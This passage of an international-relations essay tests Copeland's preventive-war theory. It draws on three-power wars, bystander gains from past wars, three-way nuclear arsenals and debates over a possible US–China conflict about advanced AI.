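His first case is the eastern Mediterranean from 281 to 202 BC, after Alexander the Great's empire broke up. Egypt could field 70,000 to 75,000 troops, the Seleucid Empire in Asia 60,000 to 70,000, and Macedon about 40,000. The second is China's Three Kingdoms, from 214 to 264 AD. Wei had about 500,000 troops, while late figures for its southern rivals are 230,000 for Wu and 102,000 for Shu. The third is China from 535 to 577, when two northern states and one southern state competed to reunify the country. All three changed dynasty and name during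 the period. The northwestern state, which became Northern Zhou, had expanded its army from around 50,000 to 170,000 by the end.

| Date | Attacker and main target | Attacker's rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 BC | Seleucids against Egypt | Second | Defeat |
| 260 BC | Seleucids, with Macedon, against Egypt | Second | Nothing decisive |
| 246 BC | Egypt against the Seleucids | First | Gains in Syria and Asia Minor |
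| 219 BC | Seleucids against Egypt | Second | Defeat |
| 219 AD | Shu against Wei | Second | Failure; Wu seizes Shu's eastern lands |
| 253 | Wu against Wei | Second | Defeat |
| 263 | Wei against Shu | First | Conquest |
| 547 | Liang against Eastern Wei | Second | Failure; Western Wei takes much of Liang |
| 576 | Northern Zhou against Northern Qi | Second | Conquest |

These nine central wars took place over 174 years, or one every 19 years. Motin gives one every 39 years in systems with more than three great powers and one every 35 in bipolar systems. If three-power systems had wars only as often as those larger systems, the chance of nine or more in 174 years would be about 4 percent. That assumes each war is a separate event, which is doubtful here, since Motin remarks that the fighting among the Three Kingdoms was almost continuous and could pass for a single war. Counting it as one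 war lowers the rate to one every 25 years.

A footnote in Motin's article supports Copeland more strongly than the main text counts against him. Using a larger dataset, it gives a rate of one central war every 31 years in bipolar systems and one every 85 years in systems with more than three great powers. If these rates are right, systems with several great powers are safer than bipolar ones, as Copeland says, but systems with three may be an exception.

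The second-ranked state started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. This fits poorly with a theory in which the strongest state attacks. Motin argues that the second-ranked state wants to remove the leader and knows the third is unlikely to help the leader win. States balance against the strongest state, which in Copeland's cases is also the attacker, so the attacker faces the coalition. When the second-ranked state attacks, balancing protects it and may even bring it a partner, as it did when Macedon joined the Seleucids in 260 BC.

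Superiority mattered much more for the results. The strongest state attacked twice and gained both times. The second-ranked state attacked seven times, won outright once and failed at least five times. Copeland's threshold looks like sensible advice, though these rulers did not follow it. The wars are not a direct test of Copeland's theory, because Motin does not ask whether the attackers feared decline.

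Bystanders' fortunes vary widely. An attacker that exhausts itself has good reason to worry about an idle neighbour, since twice a third power took the attacker's land. While Shu was fighting Wei in 219, Wu attacked Shu from the east, having declared allegiance to Wei two years earlier so that it would be free to act. After Liang's invasion of Eastern Wei failed and a revolt spread into Liang, Western Wei invaded Liang.

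In the two conquests, by contrast, the bystander was the next state to fall. When Wei attacked Shu in 263, Wu tried to help Shu with diversionary attacks, failed, and then took what it could of Shu's territory. Wei gained far more, and the northern state destroyed Wu in 280. When Northern Zhou overran Northern Qi in 577, the southern state, Chen, also tried to seize land but lost it again. The Sui dynasty, which inherited Zhou's enlarged state, soon conquered Chen.

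Motin's arithmetic for such systems shows why. If the three powers have 9, 6 and 3 points, and the first beats the second without losses, it can reach 15 while the bystander stays at 3. With attrition under the square law, the winner keeps √(81 − 36), or about 6.7 points, before spoils. The bystander then gains on the winner, but it loses ground if the winner can use more than 2.3 of the loser's 6 points, or about 38 percent. Ancient conquerors took land, peasants and soldiers largely intact. An industrial economy may be harder to capture in working order, so these cases probably understate what a modern bystander could gain.

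### Who joins a war

Copeland's other danger requires third powers to come to the victim's aid. Ruggiero (2023), in *What Makes a World War?*, estimates how often they do, using 2,436 international disputes from 1816 to 2014. In his model, one state gets the chance to attack a rival. If it attacks, every other relevant state decides whether to enter the war on its own side or stay out, without knowing what the rest will do. Each side's chance of winning depends on who fights. Ruggiero finds the values of winning, losing and keeping the peace that best explain the choices states made.

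Potential supporters of the attacker are more likely to join when the attacker's side is stronger, and potential supporters of the target are less likely to. By his figures, when the two sides are evenly matched, a potential supporter of the attacker joins about 19 percent of the time and a potential supporter of the target about 6 percent. If the balance shifts enough to raise the attacker's chance of winning by one percentage point, the first figure rises to about 25 percent and the second falls to 5. Political scientists call siding with the strong "bandwagoning", and this pattern counts against the expectation that a coalition will form against a powerful attacker.

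There are three reasons not to read too much into this evidence. The first, which Ruggiero gives, is that a state that expects a hostile coalition usually does not attack, so the wars in which a coalition would have formed are missing from the data. Copeland's theory predicts this gap.

The sorting of states into sides also exaggerates the difference. Ruggiero counts a state that stayed out as a potential supporter of the attacker only if it was the attacker's formal ally or the target's strategic rival. All other states that stayed out count as potential supporters of the target, including neighbours and major powers with no stake in the quarrel. Such states rarely join any dispute, so the low rate of joining on the target's side is partly a result of the sorting. Finally, the disputes range from quarrels over fishing to world wars, and the balance of power explains only about 5 percent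 of the variation in joining among the attacker's potential supporters and 2 percent among the target's.

Another of Ruggiero's results supports the idea that potential joiners restrain attackers. He compares the estimated world with a hypothetical one in which no state cares how any other fares. Economic and political ties make most states less willing to join wars, and in every period before 1989 they make most potential attackers more willing to start them. For 1914–88, the ties lower the chance of joining by 11 percentage points on average and raise the chance of attack by 22. In Ruggiero's interpretation, attackers usually have more potential enemies than helpers, so they benefit when every state is less willing to join. The ties also change what an attacker wants, so weaker opposition may not account for all of the 22 points.

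In Ruggiero's model, a bystander gains when the side it favors wins. In 1816–69, such a state received an estimated 79 percent of the reward that a state fighting on that side received. By 1989–2014, the estimate had fallen to 5 percent. Copeland describes a different gain, which a neutral state makes when war weakens both sides. Winners in Ruggiero's model do not come out of the war weaker, so his estimates cannot show whether neutral states gain in this way.

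### More wars, but which ones?

The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) reviews the wider literature and finds that more wars occur in multipolar periods, but that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. Copeland could accept these findings, since his threshold applies only to major wars.

The review is weak support, however. Part of its case that great-power war is less likely under multipolarity is theoretical and relies on Copeland, among others, so it can't count as independent confirmation of his argument. The review also acknowledges problems with the evidence. There have been few systems that were not multipolar, and three analyses classify 1919 in three different ways. Nearly every analysis also relies on the Cold War, even though nuclear weapons had a separate effect.

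The number of great powers also doesn't explain the biggest change in how much of the time Europe's great powers were at war. According to *The Past and Future of War*, wars involving the great powers were under way for 95 percent of the period from 1500 to 1700, 71 percent of the eighteenth century and only 29 percent of the years from 1815 to 1914. Europe had several great powers for nearly all of that time. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) describes a similar finding by the political scientist Ted Hopf, who compared 1495–1521 with 1521–59. The number of great powers changed between the two periods, but the frequency of war hardly did.

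*The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* (Nilsson 2021) tested five measures of polarity on wars from 1816 to 1992 and found initial evidence that wars last longer on average when there are more great powers. Longer wars usually mean heavier losses, and so a larger gain for any power that stays out. Leaders who knew this would have a reason to hesitate before starting a war, apart from any concern about coalitions.

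### Fear of a coalition or fear of bystanders

Copeland's list cannot distinguish between these two fears, because his definition of a major war leaves out bystanders. The list can show that attackers were, or thought they were, strong enough to fight a coalition, but not whether they worried about a power that stayed neutral.

Smaller wars did have bystanders. France fought Austria in 1859, Prussia and Italy fought Austria in 1866, and Prussia and its German allies fought France in 1870. Britain and Russia stayed out of all three, and no coalition saved the loser. Each war was over within a year, so the winners lost little. The war of 1870 fits Copeland's argument least well, because France declared it partly out of alarm at Prussia's growth, with no ally and no marked superiority. But French leaders badly overrated their army, and a government that expects an easy win has little reason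 to fear a hostile coalition or losses that would benefit bystanders.

A theory without Copeland's bystander gain can also account for much of this record. Frendem explains Europe's great-power wars between 1823 and 1914 by whether the attacker stood to gain enough and could expect to win, given who might intervene. He mentions that war weakens both fighters, but only while it lasts.

In principle, fear of a bystander's gains and fear of a coalition would lead to different behaviour. With equal rivals and the square law, an attacker needs about 1.41 times a rival's strength to end level with a bystander and more than 2 times to beat a coalition of two. A declining state at 1.7 would finish stronger than a neutral bystander but would lose to a coalition, so if it held back, fear of a coalition would be the likelier reason. If a state at 1.2 was sure of its neighbour's neutrality and expected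 to win but still held back, that would suggest it feared the bystander's gains. Historians cannot measure strength that finely. By the estimate Copeland cites, Germany in 1914 was nearly a match for Britain, France and Russia together, which puts it above both thresholds. In 1939, if Posen is right about France, Germany was below both.

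## What bystanders gained from past wars, and what leaders expected

The United States stayed out of the First World War until April 1917 and sold goods to the countries at war. Its output rose while most of Europe's fell. The shares below come from figures in Broadberry and Harrison (2005), *The Economics of World War I*. They use Austria's wartime index for all of Austria-Hungary and leave out Italy and Japan.

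| Share of the six powers' output | 1913 | 1916 | 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 40% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| Germany | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| Russia | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| France | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Austria-Hungary | 7% | 5% | 5% |

American output grew by 11.5 percent between 1913 and 1916, close to its prewar pace, while the European powers did much worse than usual. If the other five had kept growing at 2.2 percent a year, the normal rate in Europe before the war, the American share in 1916 would have been about 36 percent. The war therefore accounts for roughly four of the five points the United States had gained by then.

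Britain's share also rose, although it was fighting. By 1916 the United States had gained 36 percent on Germany in relative output, but only 3 percent on Britain. Output is a misleading measure of Britain's position, however, because so much of it went into the war. Government spending rose from 8 percent of British national income in 1913 to 64 percent in 1916, when it was still below 2 percent in the United States.

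### Who owed whom

Britain's losses are easier to see in its finances. Its trade deficit with the United States tripled from £75 million in 1914 to £227 million in 1916, according to the historian Martin Horn's 1914-1918-online article on British war finance. Britain was also paying for much of what its allies bought there. To cover these costs, it shipped gold, sold American securities and borrowed. By the spring of 1917, its overdraft with the bank J.P. Morgan was nearly $400 million.

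Americans went from owing foreigners a net $2.2 billion in 1914 to being owed a net $6.4 billion in 1919, according to the economic historian Hugh Rockoff. Britain lost about 24 percent of its overseas assets in the war, though it still had more investments abroad than any other country. Germany did worse, and 1914-1918-online's *War Finance* (2018) estimates that at least half of its foreign investments were in enemy territory when the war began, and that it raised money equal to another fifth of those investments by selling securities and exporting gold.

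The 1919 figure includes 19 months in which the United States was at war, so neutrality does not explain all of the change, though most of it probably came earlier. According to a reference article from EBSCO, Europe's payments deficit between July 1914 and April 1917 was about $5.5 billion, of which $1 billion reached the United States as gold. If the whole deficit was with the United States, Europe had to cover the other $4.5 billion by borrowing or selling assets. That is twice the net American debt of 1914, so the United States was already a creditor when it entered the war.

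The United States might have become a creditor nation even without the First World War. *International trade*, an older textbook, notes that by 1914 the country was nearing the end of its years as a borrower and was already lending to Canada and Central America. The war brought about the change in less than a decade, when it would normally have taken a generation or two.

President Wilson tried to use the new financial advantage to force the Allies to accept his mediation while the United States was still neutral. In late November 1916, he had the Federal Reserve warn Americans against further lending to the fighting countries, days before J.P. Morgan was due to float a $1.5 billion loan for Britain and France. The Allies fought on, but the episode showed how much they depended on a neutral country's credit. An attacker worried about a bystander's gain fears this kind of leverage as well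 as a later attack.

The gain was also hard to keep. American exports to Europe grew from $1.5 billion in 1913 to $4.1 billion in 1917, and nearly all of this trade was with the Allies. Germany responded with unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917, which brought the United States into the war two months later. Rockoff cites an estimate that the war cost the United States $32 billion, including its loans to allies. The country's creditor position improved by only $8.6 billion from 1914 to 1919.

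Smaller neutrals stayed out of the war and did well for longer. Between 1913 and 1929, output grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year in six countries that Broadberry and Harrison list as neutral, and by 1.2 percent in six that fought. Over 16 years, the neutrals' output grew by about 27 percent relative to that of the countries that fought. Part of this gain may have other causes, since the neutrals were all small, and Finland belonged to the Russian Empire until 1917 and then had a civil war.

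### When outside countries lose

The American case is unusual. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 economies and the outbreak of fighting at 694 war sites since 1870, including civil and colonial wars as well as wars between states. A war site is a country with fighting on its own soil. In a war of average intensity, output at a war site falls almost 10 percent below its previous trend after about four years and takes about twelve years to recover fully.

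A country outside the war loses about 2 percent of its output if its imports from the war site equalled 3 percent of its output before the war. Countries that share no border with the war site and trade little with it are largely unaffected. Most bystanders therefore gain only in relative terms. If output at the war site falls from 100 to 90, an unaffected bystander's output rises 11 percent relative to the war site's, and the exposed trading partner's still rises 9 percent.

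Very close trading partners may gain nothing. Canada's imports from the United States equal about 15 percent of Canadian output. Federle and colleagues find that the damage rises in proportion to trade, which implies that a war on American soil would reduce Canada's output by about 10 percent, the same share the United States would lose. This extrapolates well beyond the levels of trade they illustrate, but it is clear enough that closer trade means greater damage.

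In an earlier version of the paper, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2024) looked only at large wars between states and reported that output in very distant countries could rise. They also found heavier losses nearby, with output falling by 30 percent at the war site and by more than 10 percent in neighbouring countries. The later version covers many more wars, most of them smaller, and reports no such gain for distant countries.

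The most important finding for Copeland is that countries fighting away from home lose no output on average, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade. A bystander therefore gains on the country where the fighting takes place, which may not be the attacker. If an attacker fights entirely on its rival's land and keeps its output at 100, while a bystander that traded with the rival drops to 98, the bystander loses ground to the attacker.

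This does not rule out the attrition Copeland describes, since output leaves out dead soldiers and debt, and an attacker that loses does worse than one that wins. Wars between great powers also tend to reach the attacker's territory if they last long enough. But the typical effect on output is small, which is a reason for caution about large economic gains. In the median war between states in the data, casualties equaled 0.26 percent of the war site's population. Scaled down from the average case, that implies a loss of little more than 1 percent of output.

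The size of the First World War may explain why the American boom of 1914–17 doesn't fit this pattern. Federle and colleagues find that war sites import more at first and that countries fighting elsewhere export more, but both effects disappear when they exclude the two world wars. They suggest that military trade in continent-sized wars may explain the difference. Bystanders seem to gain only when a war is very large and they have something to sell to the countries fighting it.

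### Outside countries in the 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. The price of Brent crude oil rose from about $72 a barrel to nearly $120, then fell to about 20 percent above its prewar level by late August (Sedensky 2026, *Investors prosper and consumers pay*). The worldwide recession that some had predicted did not happen. In July, the International Monetary Fund attributed this to enthusiasm for AI, which it said had offset the drag from the war.

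A country that exports five million barrels of oil a day earns an extra $72 million daily if the price rises 20 percent. Its customers pay for this, so the gain comes from other bystanders, whereas the gain Copeland describes comes from the losses of those who fight.

The European Union was among those that paid more for fuel. *Раскрученный Brent* (Анасьева and Сечкин, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, put the EU's extra fuel bill at €41 billion by mid-June. A Russian newspaper has reasons to dwell on Europe's difficulties, but even if the figure is accurate, it is only about 0.2 percent of the EU's annual output.

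Russia sells oil, and in March the Centre for European Reform judged in *War in Iran* that the war was good news for Moscow and bad news for Europe, Ukraine and ultimately the United States. In June, Svoboda (2026) argued in *Ani vojna na Blízkom východe neprinášala Rusku len výhody*, a commentary in a Slovak business daily, that the war had not brought Russia only advantages. Svoboda saw the enormous and growing cost of the war against Ukraine as the Russian budget's biggest problem, far ahead of anything to do with oil and gas. A bystander that is fighting its own war elsewhere can spend its gains as fast as they come in.

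The Centre for European Reform also named China as a possible long-term winner. China buys far more oil than it sells, so the price rise hurts it, as it does Europe. Any Chinese gain would have to come from the United States using up weapons and money and losing allied goodwill in the war, and that gain would take years to measure.

### Wars that ended too soon for the bystander

In 1866 Prussia and Austria were about to fight over which of them would lead Germany. The French emperor, Napoleon III, encouraged Italy to ally with Prussia, then signed a secret treaty with Austria on 12 June. France promised to stay neutral. In return, Austria promised to give up Venetia, which Napoleon meant to pass on to Italy, and not to upset the balance of power in Germany without consulting him. Historians generally think he expected a long war, probably with Austria ahead, in which both sides would eventually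 need France to mediate. The treaty fits that view, since it protected him mainly against an Austrian victory.

The Prussian army beat the main Austrian force at Königgrätz on 3 July, less than three weeks after the fighting began, and lost about 9,000 of its roughly 220,000 men there. The war lasted seven weeks. Napoleon's foreign minister urged him to send troops to the Rhine, but he did not. When Napoleon asked for German territory as compensation in August, the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck refused. The south German states, alarmed by French ambitions, signed secret alliances with Prussia.

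In 1866 Prussia annexed land with more than four million people, adding over a fifth to its population of 19 million. That raised its population from half of France's to more than 60 percent. In the earlier notation for an attacker's strength after a war, ℓ was tiny and g was large, so Prussia gained on France, the bystander. Four years later France fought the enlarged Prussia and lost.

Stalin made a similar bet in 1939, and in his case the expectation is on record. Georgi Dimitrov, the Bulgarian who ran the Communist International in Moscow, wrote down a remark Stalin made that September. Robert Fulford's column *Dimitrov's odd habit* (2003) quotes it from Dimitrov's diary. Stalin said that two groups of capitalist countries were at war and that he saw nothing wrong in their "having a good hard fight and weakening each other." He added that Hitler was shaking the capitalist system without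 meaning to.

France surrendered in June 1940 after six weeks of fighting. Fewer than 50,000 Germans had died, and Germany took over much of the economy of western Europe. When it attacked the Soviet Union a year later, it had no other large army to fight on the continent. In return for his neutrality, Stalin had gained territory from Finland to Romania, and the Red Army had more than doubled in size between 1939 and June 1941. But about 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war that followed.

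Other leaders understood that a bystander needs the fighting to last. Hitler told his commanders at a conference in November 1937, recorded by his adjutant Friedrich Hossbach, that a complete victory for Franco in Spain was not desirable, because Germany benefited from continued tension in the Mediterranean. Harry Truman, then a senator, said in June 1941 that the United States should help whichever of Germany and Russia was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other as possible. Truman's proposal is more practical because it gives the bystander a way to prolong the war. Napoleon III could have supported the weaker side after Königgrätz but did not.

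| Bystander | Length of the war it sat out | Result for the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1914–17 | 32 months, still going when it joined | Large gain on Germany, small gain on Britain in output and a larger one in finance |
| France, 1866 | Seven weeks | Lost ground to the winner |
| Soviet Union, 1940 | Six weeks in the west | Gained land and time, but faced a stronger Germany alone |

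A war's length is only a rough guide to how much a bystander gains. A long war usually means that neither side could win without heavy losses, but Federle and colleagues found no systematic difference in economic damage between wars of up to three years and longer ones. The bystander's gain depends on how much the winner loses and captures, and in 1866 and 1940 the damage fell almost entirely on the loser.

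Copeland's argument has a timing problem. If an attacker wrongly expects a quick victory, as Germany did in 1914, the bystander makes a gain that the attacker did not take into account when it decided to attack.

### What leaders said about third powers

In a 1901 speech that Rockoff quotes, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that a European war would end in the ruin of the loser and "the scarcely less fatal commercial dislocation and exhaustion of the conquerors." He was describing the attrition that Copeland discusses, 13 years before the First World War. In this passage, Churchill does not mention anyone who might profit from the exhaustion. A document counts as evidence for the bystander gain only if it names the third power and treats that power's gain as a reason not to fight.

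In July 1866, Bismarck cited third powers as a reason for restraint, but only after Prussia had defeated Austria at Königgrätz. King William of Prussia and his generals wanted to press on towards Vienna and take Austrian land. Six days after the battle, Bismarck complained in a letter to his wife that he had the thankless task of pointing out that Prussia shared Europe with three other powers that hated and envied it. He worried that France or Russia would step in. He got his way, and Austria lost no territory to Prussia. The danger of a coalition made him shorten the war and moderate the peace, but it had not stopped him from starting the war.

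On 29 July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, offered Britain a promise that Germany would take no territory from France in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. The British government refused. The offer shows that Bethmann was willing to give up some spoils to avoid fighting Britain, a likely opponent, even if Britain might gain as a bystander. It doesn't prove that he ignored those possible gains, because an attacker would always rather have a third power neutral than hostile.

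Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, gave the clearest statement of the other fear, that a war to stop a rising state would benefit a third power. German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland on 7 March 1936, when France was still strong enough to drive them out. When the cabinet discussed the crisis four days later, Baldwin argued against war, saying that France might succeed in smashing Germany with Russian help but that the result would probably be a Bolshevik Germany. The example is imperfect because Baldwin imagined Russia helping France rather than staying out of the war, and because Britain had other reasons for restraint, including weak armed forces and a public that didn't want to fight.

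During the Cold War, would-be attackers asked the third power directly how it would respond. In 1963 China was working towards its first nuclear test, and President Kennedy wanted to prevent it. In July he instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test than attack it unprovoked and alone, though they remained open to joint action with Moscow. China tested its bomb the next month. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

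The American officials wanted a partner, as Austria had before the Seven Years War, or at least consent. This is weak evidence of whether they feared a bystander's gain, because a few air raids would hardly have weakened the United States.

### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Five years later the roles had changed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969 and clashed again in Xinjiang in August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, an official at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman's record of the conversation is now public.

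The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and China had at most a few dozen. The Soviets therefore had the clear superiority that Copeland requires, and they faced a rival that would be much more dangerous in ten years. The third great power was the United States.

Nixon had already raised the matter with his own government at a meeting on 14 August. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, recalled in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) that Nixon startled his colleagues by calling the Soviet Union the more aggressive side and said it was against American interests to let China be "smashed" in a war. The United States, the bystander in this case, expected to lose from a Soviet attack. Nixon was thinking about a quick Soviet victory, which would have weakened Moscow little (a small ℓ in the terms used above) and freed the forces it kept on its long border with China.

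Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, gave the American answer in a speech on 5 September. He said that the United States did not seek to exploit the quarrel for its own advantage, but could not fail to be deeply concerned if it grew into a massive breach of international peace. He was promising to forgo a bystander's gain, while hinting vaguely that the United States might not remain a bystander.

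On 11 September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport, and border talks opened in October. It is unclear whether the American position influenced this. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had wanted a massive strike on China. In his account, the Soviet embassy in Washington reported that the United States would not stay passive and that an attack risked a serious confrontation. If this is accurate, Soviet leaders did name the United States as a reason for restraint. But Shevchenko was not in the Politburo, so he was repeating what he had heard.

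Chinese leaders made a similar judgement. Mao had asked four marshals, led by Chen Yi, to assess the danger of war. In reports from July and September 1969, published in English translation in 1998, they wrote that the United States hoped to sit on a mountain top and watch two tigers, China and the Soviet Union, fight. They also thought that Moscow was worried about the American reaction. They concluded that the United States did not want the Soviet Union to win such a war, because a victorious Soviet Union would control more land and people than the United States did.

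The image of the two tigers sums up the bystander gain, but it comes from the likely victim, who was guessing what others were thinking.

Scholars have offered other reasons for Soviet restraint. Lyle Goldstein (2003), in *Do Nascent WMD Arsenals Deter?*, gives weight to China's small nuclear force. Michael Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, treats the nuclear threats largely as a means of forcing Beijing to negotiate. If he is right, Moscow may never have decided to attack, and so nothing may have held it back. The prospect of a ground war against the world's most populous country was also a deterrent. The record supports the claim that Moscow wanted to know how the United States would react, but no known Soviet document from the crisis states that Moscow held back because the United States would profit while the Soviet Union wore itself out.

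### Weapons held back for after the war

The first integrated American nuclear war plan, which took effect in 1961, provided for a full strike on China as well as the Soviet Union, even if China had taken no part in the war. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected at a briefing that killing millions of Chinese in somebody else's war was not the American way. The planners' stated reason was that the two countries formed a single communist bloc. They did not yet see bystander gains as a problem, but attacking both countries would have left no great power untouched to profit from the war. The next version of the plan let the president leave China out.

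Once China could be spared in a nuclear war, it could emerge as the strongest surviving power. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which set the aims of American nuclear planning. If a war could not be kept limited, the United States was to keep surviving forces in reserve for "protection and coercion" during and after the conflict. It was also to destroy the resources the enemy would need to recover quickly as a major power, and to limit damage to the resources that supported American power.

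These aims concern relative power after a war, which is what Copeland expects leaders to care about. The reserve had an obvious use against the Soviet Union, since a state that has fired all its weapons can't threaten further damage or bargain over how the war ends. It may also have been partly a precaution against China, but the clause doesn't mention a third power. Without a document that gives the reason for the reserve, the link to bystanders remains an inference.

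Soviet leaders worried that a third power might set off a war between the Soviet Union and the United States, which strategists call a catalytic war. At arms control talks in Vienna in July 1970, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov suggested to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, that their countries agree to act together against a "provocative" nuclear attack by another power. Kissinger thought the proposal was aimed at China, and the United States turned it down.

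### Three large nuclear arsenals

China's growing arsenal has revived these questions. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

Andrew Krepinevich (2022), in *The New Nuclear Age*, argues that three large arsenals are less stable than two. Two rivals can both accept parity. With three, each may want to match the other two combined, and they cannot all succeed. If the arsenals are a, b and c, the three conditions are

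a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b.

Adding the inequalities gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is true only if all three arsenals are zero. Any increase that makes one state feel safe leaves another with too few weapons to feel safe, so the arms race has no natural stopping point.

A successful nuclear strike can also weaken the attacker relative to a bystander. Suppose three states have 1,550 warheads each, and one attacks another's 400 missile silos, each holding a single-warhead missile. If it aims two warheads at each silo, it uses 800 and has 750 left. Even if it destroys every silo, the victim still has 1,150 warheads and the bystander has 1,550, so the attacker now has the fewest. If each missile carried three warheads, the same 800 would destroy 1,200, and the attacker would end up ahead of its victim but still with less than half the bystander's total.

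That would be a strong form of Copeland's restraint if the ratio of warheads mattered. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter (2023) argue in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* that a state doesn't need to match its rivals' numbers to deter them, only to have enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage to any attacker. On this view, the attacker's remaining 750 warheads would be ample to deter the bystander, and the victim's 1,150 would already have been the main reason not to attack. The bystander's gain would then add little restraint beyond the fear of retaliation that already exists between two nuclear powers.

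*America's Strategic Posture* (2023), the report of a congressional commission, warned that if the United States were fighting Russia or China, the other might take the opportunity to attack somewhere else. It recommended larger and more capable forces so that the United States could deter both at once.

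## States outside a US–China conflict over AI

The United States and China have never fought over AI, so the evidence on what outside states would gain or lose comes from scenarios, war games and economic projections. These are most useful for measurable things, such as trade and chip factories, and are a poor guide to which governments would join a war.

Writers who worry about a US–China conflict over AI usually have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people do, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A country that had either one well before its rivals might very quickly become much more powerful than they are, and Fearon and Powell associate such large, rapid shifts in power with preventive war. Copeland's reasons for restraint also require at least three great powers. The Stimson Center thinks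 the world is moving toward that condition, though with a few states clearly ahead of the rest.

### Would anyone attack to stop a rival's AI?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival could secretly degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model, or physically damage data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat alone will discourage such bids, and they deny that they are recommending attacks.

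In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at the American research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat behind MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) is credible. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when its rival had done enough to justify a strike. The first state to reach superintelligence might also be able to block the attack. Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because it requires each side to be ready to strike first rather than to retaliate after being hit.

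Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see more merit in deterrence because it would slow both sides, removing much of the reason to race. But they expect it only to delay AI progress, and they warn of escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

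In RAND's main work on the question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They also found that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general. A state fighting to preserve its monopoly closely resembles Copeland's attacker, since it leads now and expects to lose its lead.

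*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that preventive war will happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the paper does not rule out preventive war. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take a similar risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

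Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make its rivals less afraid. They worry that a foreign government might expect the United States to use powerful AI to destroy it as an independent state, which they call "trampling". For this to happen, a decisive advantage must be technically possible, and the United States must obtain one and want to use it this way. If Beijing put each of these three conditions at 50 percent, given the ones before, it would put the chance of trampling at 12.5 percent. If American promises lowered the third probability to 20 percent, the overall chance would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse risk.

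Such promises are hard to believe, for reasons close to Fearon's and Copeland's. A penalty that deters the United States from breaking a promise today may not deter it once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. Its aims can also change with new leaders or with the experience of having so much power.

### Where third parties come in

Most of this debate is about two countries. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland's book as evidence that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war, but do not discuss the book's argument about systems with several great powers. They mention third parties as possible sources of propaganda and deception in a crisis. Mazarr does not ask what a neutral power would gain from a US–China conflict either. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence between major powers and a separate nonproliferation policy to prevent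 the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips, partly out of concern about terrorists.

Other writers give outsiders more of a role. Patell and Guest consider them as an audience that could punish the United States for breaking a promise, but point out that states normally hold one another to account over repeated dealings, and a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need to care. It follows that a strong bystander could make American promises more believable, because the United States would still need something from it afterwards. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays Perry World House produced with RAND, Karl Mueller suggests that an AI project shared among several countries might reassure Beijing even if China was not a member, provided that Beijing expected America's allies to moderate American behaviour.

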